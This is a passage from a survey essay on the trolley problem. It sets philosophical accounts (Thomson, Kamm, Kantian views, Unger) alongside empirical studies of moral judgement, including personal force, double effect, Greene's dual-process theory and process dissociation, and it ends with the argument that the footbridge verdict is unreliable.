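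Kamm also offers what she considers a better argument for Thomson's conclusion than Thomson's own. A trolley is about to kill eight people. A bystander can turn it to the left, where it will kill one person, or to the right, where it will block a path he needs to reach five other people, whom nobody else can save. Kamm thinks he should block the path, and so let five people die rather than kill one. If that is right, it is hard to see how he could be permitted to kill one rather than let five die in Bystander.

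Kamm tentatively answers that the two groups of five have different complaints. The bystander has no duty to rescue the people at the end of the path, so they have no complaint if he blocks the path to save the eight. But the five on the track have a complaint about being hit by the trolley. This is less clear if the wind has blown the trolley towards them, because then nobody is wronging them. Kamm has to say that they still have a complaint, though not against anyone in particular.

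### What each side must accept

If Thomson was right in 2008, Bystander is not a counterexample to the harm-avoidance rule, and most people are mistaken about the case. She recognised that this would leave a need to explain why so many find it obvious that the bystander may turn the trolley. Mahon thinks she was right and argues that Kant would have agreed with her. For Kant, the duty to help others applies only when we can help without breaking a stricter duty, such as the duty not to murder. The bystander therefore has no duty to save the five by killing the one, so his duties do not conflict.

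The rule needs revising because it forbids injuring people as well as killing them. Shaver's toenail case involves an injury, and it would be absurd to let five people die to avoid it. The blogger at Bleeding Heart Libertarians would run over a man's toe to save the five, is reluctant to kill him even to save 500, and does not know at what point between these cases harming him becomes wrong. Thomson also had no explanation of why negative duties are stricter, though Mahon notes that she thought the need for one was among the most pressing in moral theory.

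Those who think the bystander may turn the trolley must give up Thesis I. They can still say that killing is usually worse than letting die, and Kamm suggests that this difference may explain why the driver has a duty to turn the trolley while the bystander is only permitted to. She also accepts that the man on the side track may turn it back if he can, so two people may each be entitled to undo what the other has done. Thomson's three-option argument does not seem strong enough to overturn the common verdict, since each version either gives too much importance to the bystander's character or assumes that killing the workman is wrong. But her critics still have to explain why a person may kill by turning a trolley but not by dropping a man in front of it, and their explanation must cover the driver as well as the bystander.

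## Is redirecting a threat different from creating a new one?

Thomson tried twice to explain why the bystander may turn the trolley but George may not push the man, before she changed her mind about the bystander. Her 1976 paper, which Mahon quotes, treats the runaway trolley as something bad to be distributed among people. We may do something to the trolley so that it harms fewer people, but we may not do something to a person for that purpose. In 1985 Thomson replaced this with an explanation based on rights. On this account, the bystander may turn the trolley because he makes an existing threat to five people threaten one instead, by means that do not themselves infringe any of that person's rights.

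Thomson took from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin the idea that rights "trump" utilities. If an act would infringe someone's right, doing the most good overall is not enough to justify it. She did not think we could then separate the two cases by saying that the surgeon infringes the young man's right to life while the bystander infringes nobody's. If the main track were empty and the bystander turned the trolley onto the workman anyway, he would certainly infringe the workman's right to life. It is hard to see why the workman should lose that right because five other people need saving, when the young man keeps his. Saying that he loses it because turning the trolley is permissible would be circular, since the lack of a right was supposed to explain why turning is permissible. Thomson also did not think that workmen accept this risk when they take the job. She thought the bystander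 could still turn the trolley if the six people were children, or people whom somebody had shoved out of helicopters.

She therefore granted that the bystander infringes the man's right to life, and looked for something that could override that right. On this view, the bystander wrongs the man but is permitted to do so. That would explain why some people feel uneasy about turning the trolley, and why they think the bystander doesn't have to turn it.

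### The same threat, fewer victims

In Thomson's falling-ceiling case, the pump that would save five patients gasses a sixth. She compares this with a case in which lethal fumes are already escaping from a neighbouring building's heating system and drifting towards a room with five people in it, and we can deflect them towards a room with one. She thought we may deflect the fumes but may not use the pump, although either act saves five people and gasses one. The pump creates a new threat, whereas the escaping fumes will kill somebody whatever we do.

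Transplant fits the same pattern. Organ failure threatens the five patients, and the surgeon does not save them by giving the young man organ failure. It also doesn't matter who created the threat. If a villain threatens to bring a ceiling down on five people unless we gas one, we must refuse. But if he has already sent a trolley towards five people, we may turn it towards one.

Thomson called this permission a "distributive exemption". She admitted that it was not clear to her why the exemption should exist, or why it should cover only this kind of case. She supported it by saying that the trolley will do harm whatever the bystander does, and that the exemption gives the verdicts that seem right. The first point gives the man on the side track little reason to accept the exemption, since the trolley would not have harmed him if the bystander had done nothing. The second is weak support,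 because she designed the exemption to give those verdicts.

### The push, the handrail and the nail file

Without a further condition, the exemption would let George push the man, because the trolley would then threaten one person instead of five. Thomson therefore also requires that the means not in themselves infringe anyone's rights. Shoving someone or toppling him off a footbridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, but turning a trolley onto a side track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights. If the trolley somehow missed the workman, the bystander would have done him no wrong.

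Suppose the man is leaning on a low handrail, and George only has to wobble it to make him fall. Thomson thought this was just as wrong as shoving him, although wobbling a handrail wrongs nobody if nobody falls, and so seems as innocent as throwing a switch. To explain why, she used "means" in a strict sense that includes the wobbling and everything else George must succeed in doing *by* wobbling if the trolley is to threaten the man. The trolley cannot threaten him unless he falls into its path, so toppling him is one of George's means. The bystander only has to get the trolley from one track to the other. The death is not among the means in either case, because the trolley threatens the victim before it kills him.

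Some infringements seem too small to matter. The bystander might have to cross the workman's land without permission to reach the switch, or use the workman's nail file to work it. Thomson was not sure that he may do so, but she deferred to people who thought it clear that he may. She concluded that only stringent rights rule out an act, and that people will disagree about which rights are stringent. Suppose the person at the switch is the mayor who promised the convalescents that no trolley would ever use their picnic track. Thomson thought he plainly may not turn the trolley onto one of them, and was surprised that some people disagreed.

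Mahon finds Thomson's solution extremely weak. He asks why the workman should care that the bystander respects his right not to be shoved, if the bystander infringes his right not to be killed. Thomson could reply that she is describing what an agent may do, not what a victim would mind. But she would still have to explain why shoving a man can make it wrong to save the five when killing him does not.

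### Kamm's principle of permissible harm

Kamm thinks saving the five can be permissible even if it creates a new threat that kills someone else. Suppose we cannot turn the trolley, but the five are on a large turntable (she calls it a lazy Susan) and we can swing them out of the way. When they reach safety, their weight sets off a rock slide that kills another person. The rocks were not threatening anyone before, so Thomson's exemption does not cover this act. Kamm treats moving the five as permissible for essentially the same reason as turning the trolley.

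Her own principle depends on how saving the five is related to harming the one. A medicine causes a patient to recover. But if nothing else threatens the five, the trolley's moving away does not cause them to be safe in this sense, because their being safe simply *is* the trolley's moving away. Kamm calls their safety the "flip side" of turning the trolley. A second trolley that knocks the first one off course is different. It causes the first trolley to move away, and so it is a "mere means" to saving the five. Her principle of permissible harm then says roughly this:

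- We may save the greater number if the lesser harm results from their being saved, or from something that has their being saved as its flip side.
- We may not save them by a mere means that directly harms someone.
- We may not use a mere means to bring about a harm that is itself a mere means to saving them.

| Case | What saves the five | What kills the one | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The trolley moves away from them | The same trolley, as it moves away | Permissible |
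| Lazy Susan | They move away from the trolley | Rocks that they dislodge | Permissible |
| Second trolley | It knocks the first trolley off course | The second trolley, on its way | Forbidden |
| Footbridge | The man's body stops the trolley | The trolley, after the agent topples him | Forbidden |

Under the principle, whether an act is permissible depends on how the victim comes to die, not on who does the killing. It therefore allows both the driver and the bystander to turn the trolley, and forbids both to drop a man in front of it. Foot's distinction between killing and letting die could not do this. The principle also forbids using the hospital gas, because the gas is a mere means and its fumes kill directly.

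Kamm suggests that these causal patterns might matter because turning the trolley substitutes one person for five, whereas toppling the man or sending in the second trolley subordinates one person to the others. We subordinate him either by using him or by treating the harm to him as less important than using a device that helps them. This goes further than Thomson's defence of her exemption, but the man on the side track could still ask why substituting him for five strangers is more respectful than running him over with a second trolley.

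The principle gives the wrong answer in a case that Kamm devised herself. A deadly tractor is also heading for the five. If we turn the trolley, it will kill one person, but it will also press a switch that stops the tractor. Turning it seems permissible. But the five would still be in the tractor's path once the trolley moved away, so turning it does not in itself save them. The turning trolley is only a means to saving them, and it kills someone directly, so the principle forbids us to turn it. Kamm concedes that she tied the permission too closely to the final good, and thinks it may be enough that turning the trolley removes *one* of the threats to the five. She had warned her audience that however many hypothetical cases they considered, "they will not be enough". In her chapter in the collection edited by Lillehammer, she continues the project with a Doctrine of Productive Purity, based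 on the idea that goods are not morally justified if we bring them about improperly.

### Using people without their consent

A simpler idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never use a person merely as a means. Thomson tried out a test on which an agent uses one person to save five only if he could not have saved them if that person had vanished just before he started. The surgeon needs the young man, but the bystander does not need the workman. Thomson gave up the idea partly because the bystander in Loop does need the one man, and partly because it is wrong for the hospital to make the gas even though it uses nobody in doing so.

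Kleingeld (2020), in *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, replies that whether we use someone depends on our reasoning, not on what would have happened without him. In her account, an agent uses a person merely as a means if she uses him as a means in her plan without making this use, as a matter of moral principle, conditional on his actual consent. The bystander turns the trolley because one death is fewer than five, and the workman plays no part in the plan. On the footbridge, the agent considers the heavy man only because his body could stop the trolley. If a thin man stood next to him, she would have no reason to push both.

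Kleingeld thinks people could turn the trolley in Loop for different reasons. Tili is willing to use people without their consent, and turns it so that the man's body will stop it. Manuela would never use anyone in this way, and turns it because one person will die instead of five. Kleingeld concludes that the ban on using people does not make turning the trolley wrong, since someone can turn it without using the man. Kahn (2024), in *Kantian Trolleyology*, objects that Kleingeld condemns every push because only the man's body can stop the trolley, which is just as true in Loop. The objection seems right, because if Manuela may think only about the number of deaths, George could say that he too is choosing one death over five.

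Kleingeld does not claim to have shown that turning the trolley is permissible, because Kant also requires us to treat people as ends. Her ban on using people merely as means does not apply to the hospital gas case, so a Kantian needs some other principle to forbid releasing the gas without also forbidding turning the trolley.

Simkulet (2013), in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, also appeals to consent but does not rely on the idea of using people. The man on the bridge can decide for himself whether to jump, so anyone who pushes him takes over a decision that was his. The worker on the side track has no such decision to make, because only the bystander can throw the switch. This explains what is insulting about the push, but it seems to fail if the man has fainted, because he can't decide anything before the trolley arrives and pushing him still looks wrong.

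Kant scholars disagree about whether he would allow the bystander to turn the trolley. Paul Guyer thinks Kant's theory requires it, because we respect humanity by preserving as many human beings as possible. Kahn points out that this seems to require pushing the man as well. Mahon thinks Kant would forbid turning the trolley. He cites Kant's notorious view that we may not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save a friend's life, and argues that if we may not lie to save a life, we surely may not kill one person to save five. Mahon's reading gives a clear answer in every case, but it has to reject the common verdict on Bystander. He also says that the bystander treats the workman merely as a means, which is hard to accept when the workman's presence does nothing to help the five.

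### Shared risk, duty and character

FitzPatrick, another contributor to Lillehammer's collection, instead defends the bystander by appealing to reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public spaces. Such norms might permit redirecting a runaway vehicle but not throwing people in front of it. Thomson's people from the helicopters are a hard case for this approach because they never chose to enter the space or share its risks.

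Helen Frowe argues that the bystander *must* turn the trolley. According to Lillehammer, Frowe assumes that we have a duty to prevent harm when we can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable burden. Graham rejects this assumption and argues that the bystander may leave the switch alone. Thomson's 1985 theory provides another objection to Frowe's argument, because under that theory turning the trolley infringes a right.

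Liezl van Zyl's chapter, *Virtue ethics and the Trolley Problem* (2022), defends the common verdicts using virtue ethics, which starts from good character rather than rules or outcomes. She points out that someone can divert the trolley, even in Loop, without seeing the workman as an object or a means to an end. Like Kleingeld, she has to explain why George could not also push the man without seeing him that way.

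### Unger's extra options

Unger (1996) argues in *Living High and Letting Die* that the contrast all these theories try to explain is an illusion. He begins with sixty people who will die of a disease unless we make an antidote from the foot of a man in a park. The man refuses, so we knock him out and cut off his foot. Most people think this is seriously wrong, although it kills nobody. Yet most approve of turning a trolley away from six people and onto one, which kills someone and saves only a tenth as many people.

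Unger suspected that philosophers had learned too little because they nearly always offered just two options, one of which was to do nothing. He therefore devised a case with four:

1. Do nothing, and the trolley kills six people.
2. Throw a switch, and it kills three people on another track.
3. Send a light trolley with two heavy passengers into the first one, and the collision kills both passengers.
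4. Start the remote-controlled roller skates of a very heavy man, who rolls in front of the trolley, stops it and dies.

Most people Unger asked thought it was good to choose the skater. But when he removed the two middle options, most thought that sending the skater to his death was terribly wrong, even though the agent does the same thing to the same man to save the same six people. Because people like to give consistent answers and are influenced by whichever case they hear first, Unger presented the cases to different people in different orders.

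This is awkward for Thomson, Kamm and Kleingeld, whose principles would all forbid using the skater in either version. They could appeal to Kamm's point that losing an option can change what we may do, but it is hard to see how the option of killing three other people could weaken the skater's claim not to be killed.

A better reply is that people may be wrong about the case with four options. Once they are comparing three ways of killing, they may choose the one with the fewest deaths and stop asking whether killing the skater is permissible at all. Unger has shown that people's verdicts are inconsistent, but not which verdict to give up. His conclusion is least convincing in Transplant, where treating the contrast as an illusion would permit the surgeon to cut up the young man.

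Alastair Norcross suggests in *Frances Kamm and the Metaphysics of Morality* that Unger's case challenges the reliability of at least some kinds of moral intuition, not just one of the two verdicts.

### Is the reluctance to push the mistake?

Consequentialists can reach Unger's conclusion without his case, since they see no basic moral difference between pushing the man and turning the trolley. They don't need a principle to separate the two acts, but they do need to explain why people are reluctant to push. Sunstein blames a heuristic that works well in ordinary life. The psychologist Joshua Greene argues in Lillehammer's collection that experiments have revealed patterns in moral thought that are not justified when examined closely.

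Philosophers have looked for a moral difference for decades without agreeing on one. Thomson later wrote of the attempts to solve the trolley problem, including her own, that "nobody produced a solution that anyone else thought satisfactory". This gives consequentialists some encouragement, because it may mean there is no moral difference.

Their opponents can answer that a distinction may be real even if nobody has stated it exactly. Kahn compares the ban on using people to Newtonian mechanics, which still explains a lot even though it fails in some cases. He thinks a single intuition about an artificial case like Loop is a poor reason to discard such a principle. The Kantian philosopher Allen Wood goes further and denies that moral principles rest on intuitions about cases. If he is right, a principle that forbids pushing does not have to match our intuitions about every trolley case.

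Treating Bystander and Footbridge alike does not by itself favour pushing, because one can also forbid both acts, as Thomson eventually did. A consequentialist who wants to permit both needs a separate reason to distrust the verdict that pushing is wrong but not the verdict that turning the trolley is permissible.

People may object to pushing the man merely because they recoil from violence at close quarters. Kamm tries to rule this out with a case in which the bystander instead turns a second trolley, which runs up onto the bridge and knocks the man into the path of the first. She doubts that people would find this permissible just because the bystander only turns a trolley. That is a prediction about other people's judgements, and Norcross thinks philosophers should check such predictions. He writes that it could at least "give one pause" if almost nobody shared the judgements on which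 an argument depends.

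## What do people judge in these cases, and does the explanation discredit either rule?

Philosophers who reported what "most people" think about the trolley cases turned out to be largely right. Two international studies have put versions of the cases to nearly 100,000 people. In every country, more people accepted turning the trolley than pushing the man, but the number who accepted pushing varied a good deal. Psychologists have tried to explain these answers, and Joshua Greene and Peter Singer argue that the explanation gives us a reason to distrust the verdict on Footbridge.

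### How many people would turn the trolley, and how many would push?

The largest sample comes from the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars whose visitors could also answer three classic trolley cases. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers of 70,000 visitors. On average across the countries, 81% said the agent should turn the trolley in Bystander, 72% said so in Loop, and 51% said he should push the man in Footbridge. In all 42 countries, support for sacrificing the one person was highest in Bystander and lowest in Footbridge.

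These visitors chose to take part, and they were not typical of their countries. Of the about 20,000 who filled in a questionnaire, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had a college education. Their youth may help explain why so many would push, since Awad and colleagues cite research in which 45% to 60% of people born after 1990 accepted sacrifices like the one in Footbridge.

Other groups are more reluctant. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Overall, 65% thought it appropriate to turn the trolley and 27% to push. The two age groups did not differ significantly, but they were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

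The same participants then read a ChatGPT-generated argument against their own answer. Afterwards, 32% reversed their verdict on turning the trolley and 37% reversed theirs on pushing, so many of these verdicts were evidently not very firm. Nobody read the same arguments from a human author, so we can't tell whether it mattered that they came from a machine.

PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the answers of about 1,740 professional philosophers to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. On Bystander, 63% accepted or leaned towards turning the trolley and 13% towards leaving it alone. On Footbridge, 22% favoured pushing and 56% opposed it. Most of the others were undecided, thought the question unclear or thought it had no true answer. Among those who took a side, about 83% favoured turning the trolley and 28% favoured pushing. About 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, sometimes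 along with another theory, so some of them must not have favoured pushing.

| Who answered | What the researchers asked | Turn the trolley | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors in 42 countries (Awad and colleagues) | What should he do? | 81% | 51% |
| Younger and older adults in Japan (Tamura and colleagues) | Is it appropriate? | 65% | 27% |
| Professional philosophers (PhilPeople) | What ought one to do? | 63% | 22% |

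Asking whether it is appropriate to turn the trolley is different from asking what one ought to do. Someone who thinks the bystander may turn the trolley but doesn't have to can easily answer "yes" to the first question but has no good answer to the second. The philosophers' figures may therefore understate how many of them think turning the trolley is permissible.

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues asked 27,502 people in 45 countries to rate acts from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). They excluded 81% of the participants from their main analysis, often because they had heard of such dilemmas before or had failed an attention check. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, notes that people in all 45 countries were more willing to approve of the sacrifice in the switch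 case than in Footbridge.

Awad and colleagues think that such a widespread pattern probably comes from basic features of human thought rather than local customs. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offer no evidence for this. The objection seems fair, because every society restricts violence, and people could learn to object to pushing in much the same way everywhere. Both large studies also relied mostly on people with internet access. In a smaller study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, indigenous people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua favoured sacrificing one person to save several less strongly than Canadians did.

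The level of approval varies with culture. Awad and colleagues found that people approved of all three sacrifices more often in countries where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones. For Bystander, the correlation across 23 countries was 0.67. They suggest that people who approve of such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, which harms them more where lost friends are hard to replace.

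### Force, touch and distance

In Footbridge, George stands close to the man, touches him and moves him with his own muscles. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, tried to find out which of these features people object to. They wrote four versions of the case and gave each participant only one. The agent, Joe, pushes a workman off the bridge with his hands, pushes him off with a pole, or drops him through a trapdoor using a switch that is either nearby or some distance away.

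Ratings did not differ significantly between the nearby and distant trapdoor switches, or between pushing by hand and pushing with a pole. But participants rated pushing with the pole significantly lower than using the nearby switch, by about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Greene and colleagues called the feature that mattered *personal force*. An agent uses personal force when his own muscles produce the force that strikes the victim, whether through his hands or through a rigid object such as a pole. Greene's book *Moral Tribes* (2013) gives the approval rates as 31% for hands, 33% for the pole, 59% for the nearby switch and 63% for the distant one.

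These figures are evidence against Kamm's prediction that people would still object if a bystander knocked the man off the bridge by turning a second trolley. Most of Greene's participants accepted using a switch to drop him.

A second story produced a similar result. Five swimmers will drown unless somebody lightens a speedboat by removing a passenger who cannot swim. On a scale where 1 meant forbidden, 4 meant permissible and 7 meant obligatory, the average rating was 2.28 for pushing him out by hand, 2.33 for pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that he fell off the back. Personal force lowered the ratings, but even the version without it averaged below "permissible".

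Greene and colleagues tested whether people reject the push because they don't believe that a man's body would stop a trolley. They asked participants how they thought Joe's plan would turn out in real life. People who expected it to go worse than the story stipulated gave lower ratings, but personal force still mattered after the researchers adjusted for these expectations.

In *Effects of personal force and physical contact on moral decision-making* (2024), Lynds and Mackinnon repeated the experiments with 268 people and partly reproduced the results. They again found lower ratings when the agent used personal force. Bago and colleagues found the effect in all three of their country groups. Compared with using the trapdoor, pushing with a pole lowered the average rating by 0.59 points in the Western group, 0.85 in the Eastern and 1.10 in the Southern.

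### Means, side effects and moral grammar

John Mikhail thinks people make moral judgements much as they judge grammar. English speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Mikhail argues that people likewise unconsciously analyse an act into its ends, means and side effects, and then apply rules such as the medieval doctrine of double effect. This theory, known as universal moral grammar, would explain why people with no philosophical training give answers that fit the doctrine.

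To test the theory, researchers need two cases that differ only in whether the death is a means. Mikhail devised a pair based on Loop. In one, the man's body stops the trolley, as in Thomson's version. In the other, a heavy object behind him would stop the trolley even if he were not there, so his death is only a side effect. In 2007 Marc Hauser, Fiery Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues published the answers of about 5,000 visitors to a website.

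| Case | How the one dies | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger turns the trolley onto a side track | Side effect | 85% |
| Loop, with a heavy object behind the man | Side effect | 72% |
| Loop, with the man's body stopping the trolley | Means | 56% |
| A bystander pushes the man off a footbridge | Means | 12% |

The two Loop cases differ by 16 percentage points, in the direction the doctrine of double effect predicts. Most people could not give a reason that justified judging the cases differently, which fits Mikhail's comparison with grammar. But the gap between the first case and the last is 73 points, so most of it must have another source.

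Greene and colleagues tested a similar pair of cases and found no significant difference. This is weaker evidence against Mikhail than it may seem, because only 152 people judged one case and 74 the other. If they had compared yes-or-no answers in groups of that size, they would have missed a real gap of 16 percentage points about one time in three.

The same experiment included two cases in which a man stands on a narrow footbridge between Joe and the switch that will turn the trolley. In one, Joe runs for the switch and knocks the man off the bridge on the way. In the other, he has to push the man aside to get past. The man dies in both cases, but his body isn't used to stop the trolley. Participants rated the deliberate push significantly lower than the collision. They rated the collision about as highly as the Loop cases, even though Joe's own body knocks the man to his death. Personal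 force seems to matter only when the agent uses it deliberately on someone to carry out his plan.

Greene and colleagues then reanalysed 19 dilemmas from an earlier study by Cushman, Liane Young and Hauser. The table gives average ratings, with 4 again meaning "permissible".

| | The harm is a means | The harm is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |

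People rated harm as a means 0.67 points lower than harm as a side effect even without personal force. With personal force, the difference grew to 1.61 points. A follower of double effect can therefore claim some support from ordinary judgement, but has to explain why the distinction matters so much more when personal force is involved. Bago and colleagues also found clear evidence of the combined effect in the Western countries they studied, but their evidence from Eastern countries was inconclusive, partly because too few participants remained after the exclusions.

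In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 published dilemmas and showed that people's answers also depend on whether the agent is among those he saves and whether the victim would have died anyway. They standardised the stories' length, style and final question because earlier work had shown that these affect judgement. Such differences in presentation are one reason to be wary of comparing the 12% who approved of pushing in Hauser's study with the 51% on the Moral Machine website.

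The order of the cases also affects people's judgments. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel found that people were less willing to approve of turning the trolley if they had judged Footbridge first. Their verdict on Footbridge hardly changed with the order.

### Greene's two-process theory

Greene's explanation of the trolley verdicts began with a brain-imaging study that he and his colleagues published in *Science* in 2001. In each of two experiments, they scanned nine people who were judging 60 dilemmas, some moral and some not. They called a moral dilemma "personal" if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group and would do more than deflect an existing threat onto someone else. This definition covered Footbridge but not Bystander.

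Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked with emotion, and less in areas linked with working memory. Participants also took longer to answer when they approved of a personal harm than when they rejected it. Greene and colleagues inferred that participants who approved had to overcome an initial emotional reaction.

Greene developed this into a theory with two processes. A fast, automatic emotional response makes people recoil from pushing the man. Slower, controlled reasoning about the harms and benefits leads them to favour saving the five. In Bystander the emotional response is weak, so reasoning usually prevails, while in Footbridge the response is strong enough to stop most people from pushing.

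The finding about response times did not hold up when Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009. They found that it depended on a few dilemmas describing acts that nearly everyone rejects at once. These quick rejections had lowered the average time for saying no. The original definition of a personal dilemma was also too crude, and the experiments on personal force were an attempt to improve on it.

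There is better evidence that emotion affects how people judge Footbridge. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain important for emotion. In highly emotional dilemmas, the patients approved of killing one person to save several more often than other people did. The sample was small, and such damage affects more than emotion, but the result is hard to explain if emotion plays no part.

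The evidence that approval requires slow reasoning is weaker. In 2008 Greene and colleagues gave people a second mental task while they judged dilemmas. The task slowed them down when they approved of the sacrifice but not when they rejected it. If it had been using up the attention they needed for reasoning, one might also expect them to approve less often, but they did not.

In a more direct test, reported in 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people for a first answer under time pressure and a second after reflection. Most people who finally chose to save the greater number had already done so in their first answer. Some people therefore seem to have an immediate intuition in favour of saving more lives, and may have an intuition against killing at the same time. Tamura and colleagues had expected their written arguments to change more minds about Bystander than about Footbridge, on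 the theory that reasoning has more influence on judgements about Bystander, but they found no significant difference.

The link between emotion and the harm-avoidance rule may also depend on which cases psychologists choose. Most people feel immediately that it is fine to tell a white lie to spare someone great distress, so anyone who condemns the lie is following a strict rule against their first reaction. Guy Kahane and colleagues used such cases in a 2012 imaging study and concluded that brain activity depended more on whether a judgement was intuitive than on whether it was utilitarian or deontological. Greene's claim that an emotional reaction helps explain why people refuse to push has held up better than the rest of his theory.

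### How can researchers measure the two inclinations separately?

A person who approves of pushing may care strongly about saving lives, or may not mind hurting people. In an ordinary dilemma, both kinds of people give the same answer. In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski proposed distinguishing the two inclinations with a technique called *process dissociation*, which psychologists had already used to study memory.

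The method uses two kinds of dilemma. In a conflict case, a harmful act would produce the best outcome, so the two rules give opposite answers. In an agreement case, the same kind of act would do more harm than good, and both rules forbid it. For example, researchers might ask whether it is acceptable to torture a prisoner to find a bomb that will kill many people, and then whether it is acceptable to do so to prevent minor damage to a building.

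Let *U* be the probability that concern for the best outcome decides a person's answer, and let *D* be the probability that aversion to harm decides it when concern for the outcome does not. In an agreement case, a person rejects the harm if either inclination decides the answer:

P(reject, rules agree) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

In a conflict case, concern for the outcome leads to accepting the harm, so the person rejects it only if aversion to harm decides:

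P(reject, rules conflict) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *U*, and we can then find *D*:

*U* = P(reject, rules agree) − P(reject, rules conflict)

*D* = P(reject, rules conflict) / (1 − *U*)

Suppose Anna rejects harm in 80% of agreement cases and 50% of conflict cases. Her *U* is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and her *D* is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71. Ben rejects harm in 50% of both kinds of case, so his *U* is 0 and his *D* is 0.50. If we had asked only about conflict cases, Anna and Ben would have looked equally utilitarian. But Ben accepts harm just as often when it does no good, so he shows no sign of caring about the outcome.

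In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used ten dilemmas of each kind and had to exclude a few participants who always gave the utilitarian answer. Such a person rejects harm in every agreement case and never in a conflict case, so *U* equals 1 and the formula for *D* divides zero by zero. This makes sense, because if concern for the outcome decides all of a person's answers, we can't see what else might have decided them.

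Conway and Gawronski's first results supported the idea of two separate inclinations. A second mental task lowered *U* but left *D* unchanged. When they tried to increase people's empathy for the victim, *D* rose but *U* did not. Since a lower *U* means that people took less account of the outcome, the effect of the second task supports Greene's theory in a way that his own 2008 experiment did not.

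In Lyu and colleagues' first experiment, 124 people discussed all 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either for moral rules or for the best consequences. The rule-based chatbot raised *D* by about one standard deviation without significantly changing *U*, and the other did the reverse. Both changes were still detectable two weeks later. But in a second experiment, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot had a lower *U* as well as a higher *D* than people who had talked to neither, so the two inclinations do not always change separately.

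The method can also help interpret the earlier experiments. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (2020) points out that people may reject personal harm more often because their aversion to harm is stronger, because they think less about the benefits, or both. Ratings of a single conflict case cannot distinguish these possibilities.

The equations rest on disputable assumptions. They assume that aversion to harm decides the answer only when concern for the outcome does not. They also count every other reason for saying no as part of *D*, so a person who dislikes getting involved will reject harmful acts and seem to have a strong aversion to harm. In 2017 Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model to deal with this. It adds cases in which following a moral norm requires the agent to act, so that researchers can separately estimate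 sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). This matters for the trolley cases because someone who leaves the switch alone may be following the harm-avoidance rule or may just prefer to do nothing.

### Is someone who would push a utilitarian?

Utilitarianism requires a willingness to sacrifice some people for others, but because it counts everyone equally, it could also require us to give away most of our money. In 2015 Kahane and colleagues reported that people who approved of sacrifices in dilemmas were no more inclined than others to identify with humanity as a whole or to make sacrifices for distant strangers. These people also tended to score higher on measures of psychopathy and self-interest.

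Kahane and colleagues later proposed that utilitarian thinking in ordinary people has two dimensions. *Instrumental harm* is readiness to harm some people for the greater good. *Impartial beneficence* is concern for everyone's welfare, including a willingness to make large personal sacrifices. They designed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire, to measure both. In one item, respondents judge whether we must give up our own leg if that is the only way to save another person's life in an emergency. A deontologist could agree that we must and still refuse to push anyone off a bridge.

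Bago and colleagues gave their participants this questionnaire. Approval of sacrifice in the dilemmas correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with instrumental harm, but only at 0.05 to 0.20 with impartial beneficence. The second correlation accounts for at most 4% of the differences between people. These results fit Kahane's distinction well, although the first is unsurprising because the questions about instrumental harm resemble the dilemmas.

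Conway, Greene and others replied in 2018 that Kahane's earlier studies had mixed together two kinds of people who approve of sacrifices, those who care about the outcome and those who don't mind the harm. When they separated these inclinations using process dissociation, they found that *U* did reflect concern for the greater good. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because someone can care about the total number of lives saved in a story without being prepared to give up a leg for a stranger, and the trolley cases test only the first.

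The 51% of website visitors who would push are therefore not necessarily utilitarians. People with psychopathic traits often approve of pushing, but this doesn't discredit utilitarianism, because a person may give the right answer for a bad reason.

### The argument that the footbridge verdict is unreliable

In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) explains that psychology might affect ethics by showing which features of a case our judgements respond to. If those features seem important when we think about them, we can turn the psychological explanation into a moral principle, but if they don't, we should trust the judgements less. He thinks Footbridge is the second kind of case. If a friend rang from the tracks to ask for moral advice, we would not say that the answer depended on whether he had to use his hands or a switch.

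Singer added an evolutionary explanation in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). For most of human history, people could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. We therefore inherited a strong aversion to such acts, but not to throwing switches, which our ancestors could not do. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether a way of killing first became possible a million years ago or two hundred years ago.

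We can set out their argument as follows.

1. People judge that pushing the man is wrong because they react emotionally to the use of personal force.
2. Whether an agent uses personal force is morally irrelevant.
3. If a judgement depends on something morally irrelevant, it is not good evidence of what is right.
4. So the common verdict on Footbridge is not good evidence that pushing is wrong.
5. The judgement that we should save the greater number does not depend on anything morally irrelevant.
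6. So we should decide Footbridge by the number of lives, and the agent should push.

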